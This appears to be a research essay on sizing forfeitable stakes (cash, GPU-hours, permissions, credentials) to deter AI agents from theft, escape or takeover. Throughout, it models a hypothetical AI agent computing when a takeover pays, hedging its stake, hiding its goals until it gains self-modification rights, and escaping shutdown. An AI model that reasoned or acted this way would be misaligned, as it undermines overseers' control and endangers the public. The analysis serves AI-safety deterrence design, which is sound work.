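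A large enough short position can make misconduct profitable. In *Your Loss is My Gain*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026) found that when Ethereum pools had better returns, their token prices tended to rise more afterwards. They then simulated an attacker that harms a pool while shorting its token. The attacker was more likely than not to profit for three of the pools examined, and could earn far more than the roughly 3 per cent a year from honest staking. An assessor who looked only at the attacker's small stake would miss its main source of profit.

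An agent's net exposure is how much more it would own if it kept its stake than if it forfeited it. The standard condition should use net exposure. The table assumes a one-in-five chance of detection and no other losses.

| What the prover has done with a $1 million stake | Net exposure | Deters thefts below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Gained $700,000 from a short position if forfeited | $300,000 | $75,000 |
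| Insured $800,000 of it | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Borrowed $900,000 against it | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| Sold the whole claim | $0 | $0 |

The reduction also matters for takeovers. If a prover with CARA utility (α = 0.000001) is sure to get its stake back when it cooperates, borrowing $900,000 lowers the limit on its chance of success from 63 to 9.5 per cent.

#### One stake for several clients

An agent could also promise the same stake to more than one client. Restaking does this by using staked ether to secure other services too, each with its own rules for slashing. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) describes earlier designs in which the same stake could back every service an operator joined. The main restaking system, EigenLayer, now has operators assign fractions of their stake to different groups of tasks, and the fractions can't add up to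 more than the whole.

Suppose ten clients all rely on the same $40,000 stake from the theorem prover, and a theft has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The stake is enough to deter the prover from stealing $10,000 from any one client. But if it could steal $10,000 from all ten at once, with the same chance of being caught, deterring it would take a stake of $400,000. Each client should therefore count only the part of the stake that nobody else can claim, which is $4,000 if they share it equally.

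### Remedies

Paying the agent a higher yield reduces its lock-up cost without reducing its exposure. If the client paid 8 per cent instead of 3, the theorem prover would give up $20,000 a year on its $1 million instead of $70,000. The client could keep the interest until it returned the stake, so that a thief would forfeit both, but the wait would cost an honest prover something. Lido similarly holds its new bonds as its own token, which earns staking rewards. But the client has to find the money for the higher yield, and if it does so by investing the stake in something risky, the agent has more reason to doubt that it will get the stake back.

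Gatta and colleagues also suggest asking the agent to stake an asset that is hard to sell, because the agent gives up less by locking it up. But the agent also loses nothing by forfeiting an asset it can never use, so the ideal stake would be something it can't use now but will need later.

*Split the Yield, Share the Risk* describes how some tokens can be split into a claim on the principal and a claim on the yield. An agent could then sell the yield claim for cash now and still risk losing the principal. A client that allowed this but prevented the agent from selling the principal claim would slightly reduce the agent's lock-up cost without giving up much deterrence.

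Forbidding the agent to transfer its claim prevents an open sale, but the agent still bears the full lock-up cost. It might still borrow against a promise to hand over the money when the client returns it. It could also sell the private key that controls the account. Insurance and short positions don't require a transfer, so a ban wouldn't affect them.

A lender with $900,000 at risk has a strong reason to monitor the agent, and monitoring can make detection more likely, although the lender's loss doesn't itself deter the agent. If monitoring raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, the prover's remaining $100,000 would deter thefts of up to $100,000 instead of $25,000. Without the lender, the full stake would have deterred thefts of up to $250,000.

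Lenders also have little reason to monitor when they expect small losses. *Staking Penalties on Ethereum's Consensus Layer*, posted on the forum of the lending service Aave, estimated a loss of 22.48 ETH if Ethereum slashed one Lido operator's validators, which held 8,192 ETH. It rated that loss as negligible for both Lido and Aave. The thousands of people who own a large pool's tokens have even less reason to watch each operator, because each would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

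Counting only net exposure deals with all these arrangements, if the client can discover them. The client could ask the prover to declare every loan, insurance policy and short position connected to its stake, deduct them, and ask for more money to cover any shortfall. If the prover needs $400,000 of net exposure and has only $100,000, it would have to repay $300,000 of its loan or post another $300,000 of its own. Loans on a public blockchain are fairly easy to check, but the prover could hold a short position under another name, or leave it to a copy that also wants theorems. The client can treat an undeclared hedge as a breach of the agreement, but the threat of forfeiture won't deter an agent that has hedged its whole stake.

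## Asking whether the money would survive the defection

Even a stake that the theorem prover hasn't borrowed against or hedged may be worth nothing to it after it defects. The prover can turn $1 million into theorems only while a bank or stablecoin issuer will pay out the balance, sellers of computing time accept dollars, and courts make those sellers deliver. A theft of $10,000 would leave these conditions in place, but a takeover might not.

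### The outcomes one by one

Suppose the prover has posted $500,000 and is considering a takeover with a 10 per cent chance of success.

If the takeover succeeds and overturns the banks and courts, forfeiting the stake costs the prover nothing, because nobody would have honoured its claim to the money. Even if the prover kept the banks running, the loss would hardly matter, because the $500,000 stake is one part in 200 million of a $100 trillion prize.

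If the takeover fails and the operator shuts the prover down, the prover can't spend its money whether or not the client takes it. Forfeiture then adds to the prover's loss only if someone else, such as another copy, a successor with the same goal, or a trustee, would have spent the money on theorems. An agent that cares only about its own well-being would lose nothing more from forfeiture, because it wouldn't benefit from what others did with the money.

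If the takeover fails and the prover survives, forfeiture leaves it with $500,000 less to spend on theorems. But the operator may freeze all its accounts after such an attempt, and then the prover would have lost the use of the money even without forfeiture.

If the prover cooperates, the stake is worth something to it only if the client returns the stake and the prover can use it. The probability that both happen is r.

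If the operator would shut the prover down after four in five failed attempts and otherwise leave its money alone, forfeiture makes a difference in only 18 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.2), so the stake's deterrent weight is $90,000 to a risk-neutral prover. If a trustee would keep buying theorems with the money after a shutdown, forfeiture makes a difference in 90 per cent of cases, and the weight rises to $450,000. A client worried about a takeover could therefore let the prover name a trustee to receive the stake if the operator shuts the prover down for any reason other than a breach.

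Unlike a takeover, an escape leaves the economy intact even if it succeeds. The client will probably notice that the prover has gone, so the prover forfeits its stake just when it has to start paying for its own servers. A stake is therefore more useful against escapes than against takeovers, as long as the prover would otherwise have had access to the money after escaping.

### Money the agent owned and money the client gives it

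A client can put $500,000 at risk by asking the prover to post money it already owns, or by promising to pay it $500,000 if it cooperates. The condition for deterrence is the same either way, as we saw with Thornley and MacAskill's payments, but a promised payment makes cooperation more attractive than it was before, whereas a stake makes failure worse. A stake also makes cooperation slightly less attractive, because the client might not return the money.

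The table shows how much each arrangement adds to a risk-neutral prover's advantage from cooperating. The takeover has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the client has a 10 per cent chance of breaking its word. We assume that a prover that survives a failed attempt would keep its money if it hadn't posted it.

| Chance that the prover survives a failed attempt | Posting $500,000 of its own | Promise of $500,000 from the client |
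|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| 50% | $175,000 | $450,000 |
| 10% | −$5,000 | $450,000 |
| 0% | −$50,000 | $450,000 |

In the last row, a shutdown would already leave the prover unable to spend its $500,000, so posting the money as a stake adds no penalty for rebelling. It does give an honest prover a one-in-ten chance of losing the money. An agent that expects to be shut down if it fails therefore becomes slightly more likely to rebel when a client demands a stake.

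A promised payment doesn't have this problem, but the client has to pay every honest agent. The client also has to withhold the money until the prover has cooperated, because a prover that receives the $500,000 on the first day can spend it and then rebel.

### What determines r

We can estimate r by multiplying three probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the client returns the money, a 70 per cent chance that the prover or an heir is then able to spend it, and an 80 per cent chance that dollars still buy computing time. Then r is about 0.5. With the CARA utility used earlier (α = 0.000001), a $500,000 stake deters takeovers with up to a 20 per cent chance of success, compared with 39 per cent if r were 1.

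The prover has to rely on its own estimate of these chances, and it has good reasons to doubt the client. The prover isn't a legal person, so it can't sue to get its money back. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses how to overcome this doubt when paying AIs with hidden goals to cooperate. It proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for a particular AI and spend it as the AI wished, within limits. The AI would then need to trust the foundation more than the company that built it. But the law isn't designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so the proposal also depends on choosing trustees who care about the job.

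A record of kept promises would help too, and Redwood Research recommends paying AIs immediately whenever they can show right away that they have kept their side of the bargain. Developers damage their credibility when they train models to believe false statements, since a promise to return a stake could be one of them. An enormous offer can also be less believable than a modest one, so a client who raises the promised payment from $500,000 to $5 billion may lower r.

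The prover also has to know about the stake when it decides whether to defect. A language model doesn't normally remember earlier conversations, so a prover that posted $500,000 on Monday may know nothing about it on Tuesday. The client could put a summary of the agreement in the prover's instructions, or train the prover on documents that describe it.

#### When to return the money

Redwood Research expects most of the money to stay in escrow, invested by a third party, until society is through the transition to advanced AI. Investigators with better tools could then check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Waiting makes them more likely to catch an AI that broke the deal, but it also leaves more time for the money to become worthless.

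Suppose a prover that steals will have spent its gains before anyone investigates, so only the risk of losing its $1 million stake deters it. Suppose also that the money has a 5 per cent chance each year of becoming useless. If the client investigates after one year and has a 20 per cent chance of catching the theft, the stake deters thefts of up to $190,000. If the client waits ten years and better tools raise that chance to 90 per cent, the stake deters thefts of up to $539,000. But if the prover also discounts the future at 10 per cent a year and the escrow earns no interest, the figures fall to $173,000 and $208,000, so the client gains much less by waiting.

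The delay only weakens deterrence against a takeover. Nobody needs better tools to notice an attempted takeover, and a ten-year wait with a 5 per cent yearly risk limits r to 0.6. A client that wants to deter both kinds of defection could return part of the stake early and the rest after a later investigation.

Other AIs can lower r as well. If the prover thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that some other system will overturn the economy before the client returns the stake, r can't be above 0.6, however honest the client is. The prover's good behaviour would not protect its money from that risk.

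### Stakes in a token that an attack could ruin

Blockchains offer a small-scale example of a stake whose value depends on the institution the agent might attack. Validators on a network like Ethereum stake the network's own token, which a successful attack might make worthless even without slashing.

In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) asks what stops someone from gaining a majority of the resources that run such a network and rewriting its record of payments. The attacker could then double-spend, which means sending coins to a seller, receiving the goods, and replacing the record with one in which the attacker still owns the coins.

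He starts with what honest participants spend. Anyone can join, so they keep joining until their total costs per block of transactions equal the rewards for that block, d. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, summarise the cost of an attack as follows. If an attacker needs A times the honest participants' resources for T blocks, it pays

A × d × T.

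An attack on Bitcoin costs less than twice what the network pays its participants while the attack lasts. Bitcoin has recently paid them about $250,000 per block, so an attack that lasts six blocks, or about an hour, costs less than $3 million. To deter an attack of that length that would bring in $1 billion, the network would have to pay at least $83 million per block, all the time. Budish compares this with guarding a bank by posting enough guards at the door to defeat any possible gang. Ordinary law is far cheaper because the same police and courts can protect many banks and deter robbers with punishments they rarely have to carry out.

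Budish estimates that an attack costs three to four orders of magnitude more if the attacker loses its equipment or stake, rather than only the cost of using them for an hour. That difference might explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin or Ethereum in this way. The attacker could lose its capital through legal punishment, slashing, or a collapse in the token's price. But Budish is asking whether these networks can do without the law, which leaves slashing and a price collapse.

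#### Collapse as a punishment

Suppose the theorem prover has staked $1 million of a network's token, and an attack on the network would cut the token's price by 90 per cent. If the prover attacks, it loses $900,000 even if nobody slashes it, and slashing could take only the remaining $100,000. A fully slashed prover would lose $1 million whether or not the price fell, so the price collapse replaces most of the punishment from slashing rather than adding to it. The collapse also wipes out 90 per cent of the value of honest holders' tokens, and leaves the client with tokens worth only $100,000 as compensation.

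A client shouldn't rely on a collapse in the token's price, because Budish and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that double-spends cause one. A likely collapse can also motivate an attack by a rival that wants to destroy the network or a speculator who has bet against the token.

Collapse is an even weaker deterrent when an attack needs many participants. Suppose an attacker offers the prover a bribe to join, and the prover's help has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding whether the attack succeeds. Joining adds $900 to the prover's expected loss from a collapse, so a $1,000 bribe would be enough. If the network could slash each participant who joined, the bribe would have to be far larger. Similarly, if thousands of AI agents could bring down the banks together, each agent might expect its money to become worthless whether or not it took part.

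#### When a network can punish an attacker

Budish and colleagues examine when a network can make an attacker lose its resources while sparing honest participants. They call an attack "expensive due to collapse" if everyone suffers, and look for networks where every attack is expensive without a collapse. Whether such a network is possible depends on the attacker's size and how reliably participants can communicate.

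If honest participants may go offline, no network can guarantee this against an attacker with half the resources or more. Two equally large groups could each produce their own record of payments, as if they had never heard from the other. One group is lying, but both tell the same story, so a participant who arrives later can't tell which one to punish.

If messages can take an unlimited time to arrive, an attacker needs only a third of the resources. The attacker gives different groups contradictory records, and may have time to sell everything it owns before the groups compare them. This is a reason for a network to make validators wait a long time before withdrawing their stake.

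Punishment can work if honest participants stay online and messages arrive within a known time. Budish and colleagues design a network for these conditions. It produces proof of the attacker's guilt, spreads that proof before the attacker can sell, and lets honest participants agree on a new record without the attacker's stake. The punishment works against attackers with less than two-thirds of the total stake. Budish writes that "a large-enough attacker controls the protocol's legal system", so an attacker with more than that can block the punishment.

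Slashing may deter the prover from cheating when it is one validator among thousands, but the client shouldn't expect any stake in a network's own token to stop an AI agent that could take over the network. An agent that could control the courts would escape forfeiture in the same way.

### Whether a capable agent would want to keep property

An agent that could grow rich lawfully might prefer to leave property and the courts intact, whereas we have so far assumed that the prover would always want a takeover.

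Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls an AI's best option other than a takeover the "best benign alternative". Most of the factors he compares have counterparts in our condition for deterrence. The best benign alternative is W + S, plus whatever the agent expects to earn lawfully in future. The prize is V, the chance of success is p, and failure leaves the agent with W. The condition leaves out how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do to get the prize, so an agent that hates lying may need a smaller stake than the condition suggests.

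Carlsmith points out that V has to be the value of the world the AI could actually win. Somebody might like to rule a peaceful kingdom, but if they could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, they would win a wasteland. If a takeover would destroy 99 per cent of the $100 trillion economy, a stake of about $1 million, instead of $100 million, would be enough to deter a risk-neutral prover with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

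#### The argument that trade beats seizure

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly. He argues that AIs too weak to take over would otherwise have strong reasons to escape, because the people who control them could modify them or shut them down at any time.

In a comment on Carlsmith's post, Barnett argued that an AI able to take over might not want to, because even an easy takeover could leave it slightly worse off than lawful trade. An AI that likes paperclips could sell its labour and buy a huge number of them. To take over by force, it would have to pay for a war and risk losing it, and other AIs would have as much reason to resist as humans would. He also pointed out that people's values differ, yet they rarely try to overthrow everyone else.

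The more the prover could earn lawfully, the higher its chance of success would have to be before it attempted a takeover. Suppose it could expect to earn $1 trillion lawfully, while a war would destroy half of the $100 trillion prize and failure would leave it with nothing. A risk-neutral prover would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 2 per cent. If it had only $1 million to lose, it would try at any chance above one in 50 million. Lawful earnings of $1 trillion would therefore deter it far more than any stake it could post today, though this relies on the large assumption that people would let an AI become so rich.

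The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue that giving AIs economic rights would make people safer. Under current law, they say, humans and misaligned AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by permanently disabling the other, whatever the other side does. In an invented example, each side gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Attacking therefore raises a side's payoff from 2 to 3 if the other side holds back, and from 0 to 1 if the other side attacks.

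Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Both sides could then profit from trade while they stayed at peace. If trade raised the value of peace from 2 to 4, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, because attacking would then be worth 1 and staying peaceful would be worth 0. The rights would therefore work only if both sides expected peace.

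Property rights would directly strengthen a forfeitable stake, because an agent that could sue for its money would have a higher r. *Beyond Control*, an essay on the strategic case for AI rights, adds that an AI has to own something before fines can deter it.

#### Agents that could win cheaply

These arguments are much weaker for an agent that is almost certain to win. In the game above, an AI that could take 10 by attacking would do so even if trade were worth 4. A risk-neutral prover with a 99 per cent chance of winning an undamaged $100 trillion would cooperate only if it expected to get more than $99 trillion lawfully.

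Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies on this kind of case. If an AI can take over easily and in many different ways, it needn't fear failure and can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. Even a small advantage from ruling the world is then enough to make a takeover worthwhile. By contrast, an AI that only wants to be sure it has made one paperclip would find a takeover less appealing if the attempt had even a 1 per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

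Barnett replied that as a takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise can also shrink. This could be true if a very powerful AI could earn or negotiate for almost everything it wanted. But people would then keep their property only by giving most of its value to the AI, so the stake would not give clients the protection they want from it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) reaches a similar result for two great powers. Suppose each has logarithmic utility and would get 10,000 units of resources by winning outright or 1 unit by losing. Each would prefer a guaranteed 5,000 units unless its chance of winning were above about 92 per cent. Once one power is confident of winning, sanctions and a bad reputation no longer give it a reason to keep the agreement.

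Other readers of Carlsmith's post doubted that weaker AIs would choose lawful trade either. One expected them to see almost no value in it, because their goals would hardly overlap with ours and we couldn't convincingly promise them a share of the future. Another pointed out that an AI could gain control legally, for instance through propaganda or lobbying. An agent that did this might never break its agreement with the client, and would then get its stake back.

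Barnett's argument is most convincing for agents with a modest chance of success and good lawful prospects, which a stake can also help deter. Redwood Research also focuses on AIs with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Even at 1 per cent, deterring a risk-neutral agent from seeking a $100 trillion prize would take a stake of about $1 trillion.

### Money after rapid economic change

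An agent that prefers lawful trade could still doubt that its stake will matter by the time the stake is returned. Forethought considers what might happen to today's wealth if AI causes very rapid growth and makes new resources valuable, such as sunlight captured in space.

If governments auction the new resources, money still matters, because an agent with twice as much can buy twice as much. Radio spectrum, which nobody could legally own in the early twentieth century, is a precedent. The first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million. If governments instead give every citizen an equal share, today's savings could become a tiny part of all wealth, and an AI agent would presumably get no share. If they keep the new resources in public ownership, no amount of money will buy them. The escrow company or court meant to return the stake may also not survive the upheaval.

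The theorem prover wouldn't necessarily mind owning a smaller share of the world's wealth. If computing became 100 times cheaper, its $500,000 would buy 100 times as much of it. But the prize for a takeover would grow as well. If that prize became a thousand times larger, deterring a risk-neutral prover with a one-in-a-million chance of success would take a stake of $100 billion instead of $100 million. For a prover with logarithmic utility, a $500,000 stake and another $500,000 in savings, the highest chance of success at which the stake still deters it would fall only from 3.6 to 2.7 per cent.

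A client could reduce this problem by investing the stake in assets that gain from rapid growth. Forethought mentions that philanthropists might buy options on shares in AI companies, which pay most when AI advances fastest. Such options would help a stake keep up with the prize if shareholders received the gains from growth, but not if governments gave those gains to citizens.

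## Posting compute or access instead of currency

Suppose the theorem prover bought 10,000 GPU-hours at $3 each, and its operator has since forbidden it to get more. It can still pay mathematicians, who produce one theorem for every $1,000. A thousand GPU-hours produce 12 theorems, so each hour is worth $12 to the prover. If it posts the 10,000 hours as a stake and forfeits them, it loses 120 theorems, which would cost $120,000 to replace, although the hours cost only $30,000.

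With a one-in-five chance of detection, these hours deter thefts of up to $30,000, while $30,000 in cash would deter thefts of only up to $7,500. This advantage depends on the operator's ban, because a prover that could still buy GPU-hours at $3 would replace the forfeited ones for $30,000. For each hour it forfeits, the prover loses the lesser of the hour's value to it and the cost of a replacement.

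| What the prover can buy after a forfeiture | Loss from forfeiting 10,000 hours | Deters thefts below |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of hours at $3 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| Any number of hours at $5 | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Only 4,000 hours at $3 | $84,000 | $21,000 |
| None | $120,000 | $30,000 |

An assessor should value the staked GPU-hours by the work the prover would drop if it lost them. If the prover has another 90,000 GPU-hours, it would drop its least promising searches, so the 10,000 lost hours might be worth only $4 each. A stake in kind can even be worth less to the prover than its price. If the hours were worth $1 each to the prover and it couldn't resell them, forfeiture would cost it $10,000, a third of their $30,000 price.

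Compute is also a good stake when the agent might steal compute. Suppose the prover could take 10,000 GPU-hours from the client, again with a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing them. To deter the theft, the client would need a stake of 40,000 GPU-hours, which cost $120,000 at $3 each. A cash stake would have to be $480,000, because the stolen hours are worth $12 each to the prover.

### Williamson's theory of hostages

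The economist Oliver Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, studied how trading partners can use "hostages" to make their promises believable. A good hostage is valuable to the party that gives it but almost useless to the party that holds it. Parisi (2017) illustrates this with Williamson's example of the ugly princess. A king under siege who must hand over one of his daughters gives the uglier one, because his enemies are less likely to run away with her.

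Cash is a poor hostage by this standard, because the client can use it as easily as the prover can. It would take $120,000 in cash to deter the same thefts as the 10,000 GPU-hours, and a dishonest client could keep all of it by making a false accusation. If the prover thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that, the cash deters thefts only up to $24,000 instead of $30,000. A client that seized the hours could resell them for at most $30,000, or for nothing if the provider doesn't allow transfers. This protection against false accusations matters to an agent that can't sue. Williamson (1985) argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that parties to contracts rely mainly on private arrangements like this rather than on courts.

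The disadvantage is that a hostage doesn't compensate the victim. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, distinguishes a hostage's binding effect on the person who posts it from its compensating effect for the other party. In his basic model, a hostage binds if losing it would cost the person who posts it more than they would gain by abusing trust, even if it is worth nothing to anyone else. (This is Becker's condition when detection is certain.) A client that also wants compensation could ask for enough cash to cover its likely loss, and for compute or access to provide the rest of the deterrence.

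#### Misjudging what a hostage is worth

Parisi points out that some hostages have no market price, so the holder may not know how much they matter to the person who gave them. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman gives the example of King Stephen of England, who took John Marshal's second son, William, as a hostage to guarantee an agreement. John broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen didn't carry out the threat.

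Stephen overestimated how much John would mind losing a son he thought he could replace. A client makes the same mistake if it values GPU-hours at $12 when the agent has another supplier. Stephen's threat also failed because he was unwilling to carry it out. Cutting off the prover's proof software may delay the client's own project, so the prover might doubt that the client would do it unless forfeiture were automatic.

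It is no easier to tell what an AI model values. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection on to Fish.

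For some models, access to a sympathetic person may therefore work as well as money and cost much less. But the model might have responded just to having a legitimate way to object, in which case its response to either offer isn't evidence of what it would hate to lose. Some models took fewer risks when the tokens in a gamble stood for their own GPU cores, but that doesn't show how much they wanted the cores.

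### What an agent could post

| Stake | Who can revoke it | Can the agent resell it? | How fast it loses value | What the agent could do with it once returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid compute | The cloud provider, or an operator that controls the account | Reserved server time sometimes, credits rarely | Quickly, if it expires or the shortage ends | Run any software the provider allows |
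| Access to a model or data | The developer or the data's owner | Usually not | Within seconds for some market data, or over months for a model | More of the work that the model or data helps with |
| Permissions and autonomy | The operator | No | When the operator replaces the agent | Act with less supervision |
| Non-transferable credentials | The issuer | No, though it might be able to lease them | When they need renewal, or clients stop trusting the issuer | Take work open only to holders |

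Prepaid compute can suddenly lose its extra value. If the operator lifts its ban, the cost of forfeiting the prover's 10,000 hours falls from $120,000 to $30,000, or less if GPU prices have fallen. Credits can also expire. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold prepaid credits that expire a year after purchase, so a client that held them for 18 months would have nothing to return, even to an honest agent.

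Access to data is a poor stake if the agent can copy the data before it defects. The prover could, for example, download a fixed library of proofs before stealing from the client. A live feed works better because the copied data goes out of date. Access to a model on someone else's servers also works better, as long as the agent can't copy the model's weights.

The great advantage of staking permissions and credentials is that an agent can keep using them while they are at risk, as a driver does with a licence. An honest prover therefore never loses the use of them, whereas it can't use staked GPU-hours until the client returns them.

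Suppose the prover earns $1,000 a day with permission to negotiate its own contracts and $600 without it. Losing the permission for a year would cost it about $139,000 at a 10 per cent discount rate. That loss is part of the prover's continuation value, so an assessor who has already counted it in L shouldn't add it again. It deters theft only if the prover would otherwise have kept the permission. An operator that often withdraws permissions for its own convenience gives the agent little reason to protect them. A client usually can't revoke a permission itself, so it needs the operator's help to use one as a stake.

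### Compute bonds

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a system in which agents earn economic permissions by passing tests. There are five levels of permission:

1. Doing small tasks that somebody has approved in advance.
2. Accepting contracts with verified objectives.
3. Negotiating contracts with others independently.
4. Creating sub-agents and delegating work to them.
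5. Modifying itself and expanding its capabilities.

The tests measure whether an agent follows constraints, resists false information and changes its behaviour in response to ethical objections. An agent's weakest result determines its level, and each level caps the total penalties in the agent's current contracts.

Scores decay until the agent takes the tests again. After a time t, a score R counts as

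R × e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of decay. Suppose a level requires 0.7 on every test, the agent's lowest score is 0.9 and λ is 0.5 a year. The agent then falls below the requirement after about six months. It can also face a random audit at any time, and failing one immediately lowers its level. An agent that expects to fail its next test has at most six months of the permission left to lose.

Baxi suggests compute bonds as one way to enforce the system. Agents would deposit GPU-hours or inference credits (prepaid use of a model) and forfeit them if they broke a contract or dropped a level. The paper leaves the detailed design to future work. A designer would have to decide how large to make the bond, who would hold it, and whether anyone could use the forfeited compute. If auditors could keep it, they would have a reason to fail honest agents.

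Taking the bond when an agent drops a level also punishes failures that aren't misconduct. If an honest prover has $120,000 of compute at stake and a 10 per cent chance of failing an audit, it expects to lose $12,000. If a thief that the client doesn't catch has the same chance of failing the audit, the bond deters thefts of up to $27,000 instead of $30,000. A designer could avoid this by taking compute for breaches and only lowering the level of an agent that fails a test.

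Baxi proves that an agent's total penalties stay below the ceiling for its level, provided something enforces the ceilings. The proof limits how much an agent can owe, but it doesn't show that a compute bond of any particular size would deter a breach. Baxi also acknowledges that the system still needs simulations or trials with strategic agents.

### AgentBound Tokens

In *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization*, Chaffer (2025) proposes that agents stake credentials called AgentBound Tokens. Each token would be a non-transferable record of an agent's identity and conduct, tied to its hardware, software and typical behaviour. To receive live stock exchange data, a trading agent might stake a token certifying that it obeys market rules. If it manipulated the market, the system would automatically destroy part of its stake, and it would be temporarily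 blacklisted for repeated offences. A panel of people could review disputed penalties.

An agent couldn't sell its token to a thief, but Chaffer would allow other transactions that could weaken the stake. For example, a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a delivery fleet and remain liable for the fleet's conduct. If the fleet broke the rules, the logistics agent would lose its stake, while the fleet would lose only access to the certificate. The lease would therefore need to require a stake from the fleet too.

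Chaffer also imagines agents insuring one another, and markets that bundle highly rated tokens into tradable index tokens. Like insurance or a loan on a cash stake, these arrangements would leave an agent with less to lose, even though it couldn't transfer the token itself.

The token's value also depends on how hard it is to earn another. Tokens that lose influence when an agent stops contributing may keep agents active, but also leave an inactive agent with less to lose. Chaffer presents this as a research agenda and doesn't test whether tokens deter misconduct.

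### Existing markets in compute claims

Some companies already let customers resell compute. In 2012, Amazon opened a marketplace for server reservations that customers no longer need, and the San Francisco Compute Company has let customers resell GPU time they have reserved. An assessor could use prices from these markets to value a compute stake, although the markets are not systems for forfeiting compute. Amazon has required sellers to have an American bank account, so the prover would need its operator's help to sell there.

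A market that makes compute easy to value can also make it a less useful stake. If the prover can buy replacements there, forfeiting 10,000 GPU-hours costs it no more than their market price, so the client might as well have asked for cash.

A stake in compute can also become worthless because the provider changes its rules, whether or not the agent behaves. Ethereum's gas tokens, for example, were tradable claims on cheaper computation. Users could create them when fees were low and redeem them for a refund when fees were high. In August 2021, an upgrade abolished these refunds, which made the tokens useless.

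### Stakes that make an agent more dangerous

The resource an agent most needs may also make it dangerous. Suppose the operator stopped the prover from getting more GPU-hours because the prover might use them to run copies of itself. A client that gave the prover 10,000 GPU-hours to stake would undermine that ban.

The risk of posting compute or access depends on whether the prover or the client supplies the stake. If the prover posts GPU-hours it already owns, it has less compute while the client holds them and no more than before when it gets them back. But if the client gives the prover a new permission and threatens to withdraw it after a breach, the prover can use that permission immediately and might do serious damage before the client revokes it.

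If a takeover would cost the public $100 trillion, a new permission that raised its chance by one in a million would add $100 million to the expected harm. Even an increase of one in three billion would add about $33,000, more than a client would gain by preventing a $30,000 theft. Another 10,000 GPU-hours would probably make little difference to an agent's chance of taking over, but permission to modify itself might increase it a lot. Self-modification is at the top of Baxi's list, so an agent with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it receives that permission.

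#### Freedom to spend and lasting influence

Resources differ in how freely the agent can spend them and how much lasting influence they give it.

| | Little lasting influence | Much lasting influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only for approved purposes | 10,000 GPU-hours for proof search in a sealed environment | A trust that funds mathematics for decades |
| For anything | $500 | $1 million, or servers with unrestricted internet access |

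Most agents would like more freedom if they had something useful to do with it and didn't expect somebody to take the resources away. Lasting influence appeals mainly to agents with ambitious, long-term goals. An agent that cares only about next week wouldn't mind losing a trust that pays out over decades. A stake that offers both freedom and influence is likely to matter to the widest range of agents, but it is also the most dangerous kind to return to an agent with bad goals.

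An agent that is free to use its resources as it likes may use them to gain influence. The client can keep the stake small or supervise its use, but either makes the stake a weaker deterrent. Even approved uses can be harmful. A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, an essay on trading with AIs whose goals conflict with ours, imagined an AI that claims to want only some scientific simulations and then uses them to improve its chances of a takeover.

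If the prover wants only theorems, the client can restrict its GPU-hours to proof search without weakening the stake, because the prover would have used them for that anyway and still has $120,000 to lose. But an agent that only pretends to care about theorems would lose nothing it wants by forfeiting the restricted hours. The restriction works best when the client already understands the agent's goal, and offers little protection against an agent that hides its goal to attempt a takeover.

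### Choosing between currency and kind

The client should first ask whether the agent could quickly replace the staked compute or access at its market price. If so, currency is the better stake, because it is easier to value and usually keeps its value longer.

If the agent couldn't replace forfeited compute or access, the client should find out why. If someone is withholding it for safety reasons, the client shouldn't supply it as a stake, even if currency would deter the agent much less. If the shortage has a harmless cause, the client should estimate what the compute or access is worth to the agent, and ask for it as the stake instead of currency if that is more than its market price.

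The prover's 10,000 GPU-hours have a market price of $30,000 but are worth $120,000 to the prover. If 40 per cent of the hours would expire before the client returned them, forfeiture would still cost the prover $72,000, so the client should ask for the hours. If 80 per cent would expire, forfeiture would cost only $24,000, so the client should ask for $30,000 in cash instead. If the client can't tell what the hours are worth to the prover, it should value them at no more than the prover could sell them for, or at zero if the prover couldn't sell them.

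## A full calculation, and what published sizing rules leave out

A client that decides to ask for currency still has to choose an amount, and published rules give very different amounts. Suppose the theorem prover can reach $2 million of a client's money. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives a formula under which it would have to post about $7.5 million. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment standard under which it would post at most $2 million, and might post only $260,000. Neither rule accounts for whether the agent has borrowed against its stake, or what it could gain besides the client's money.

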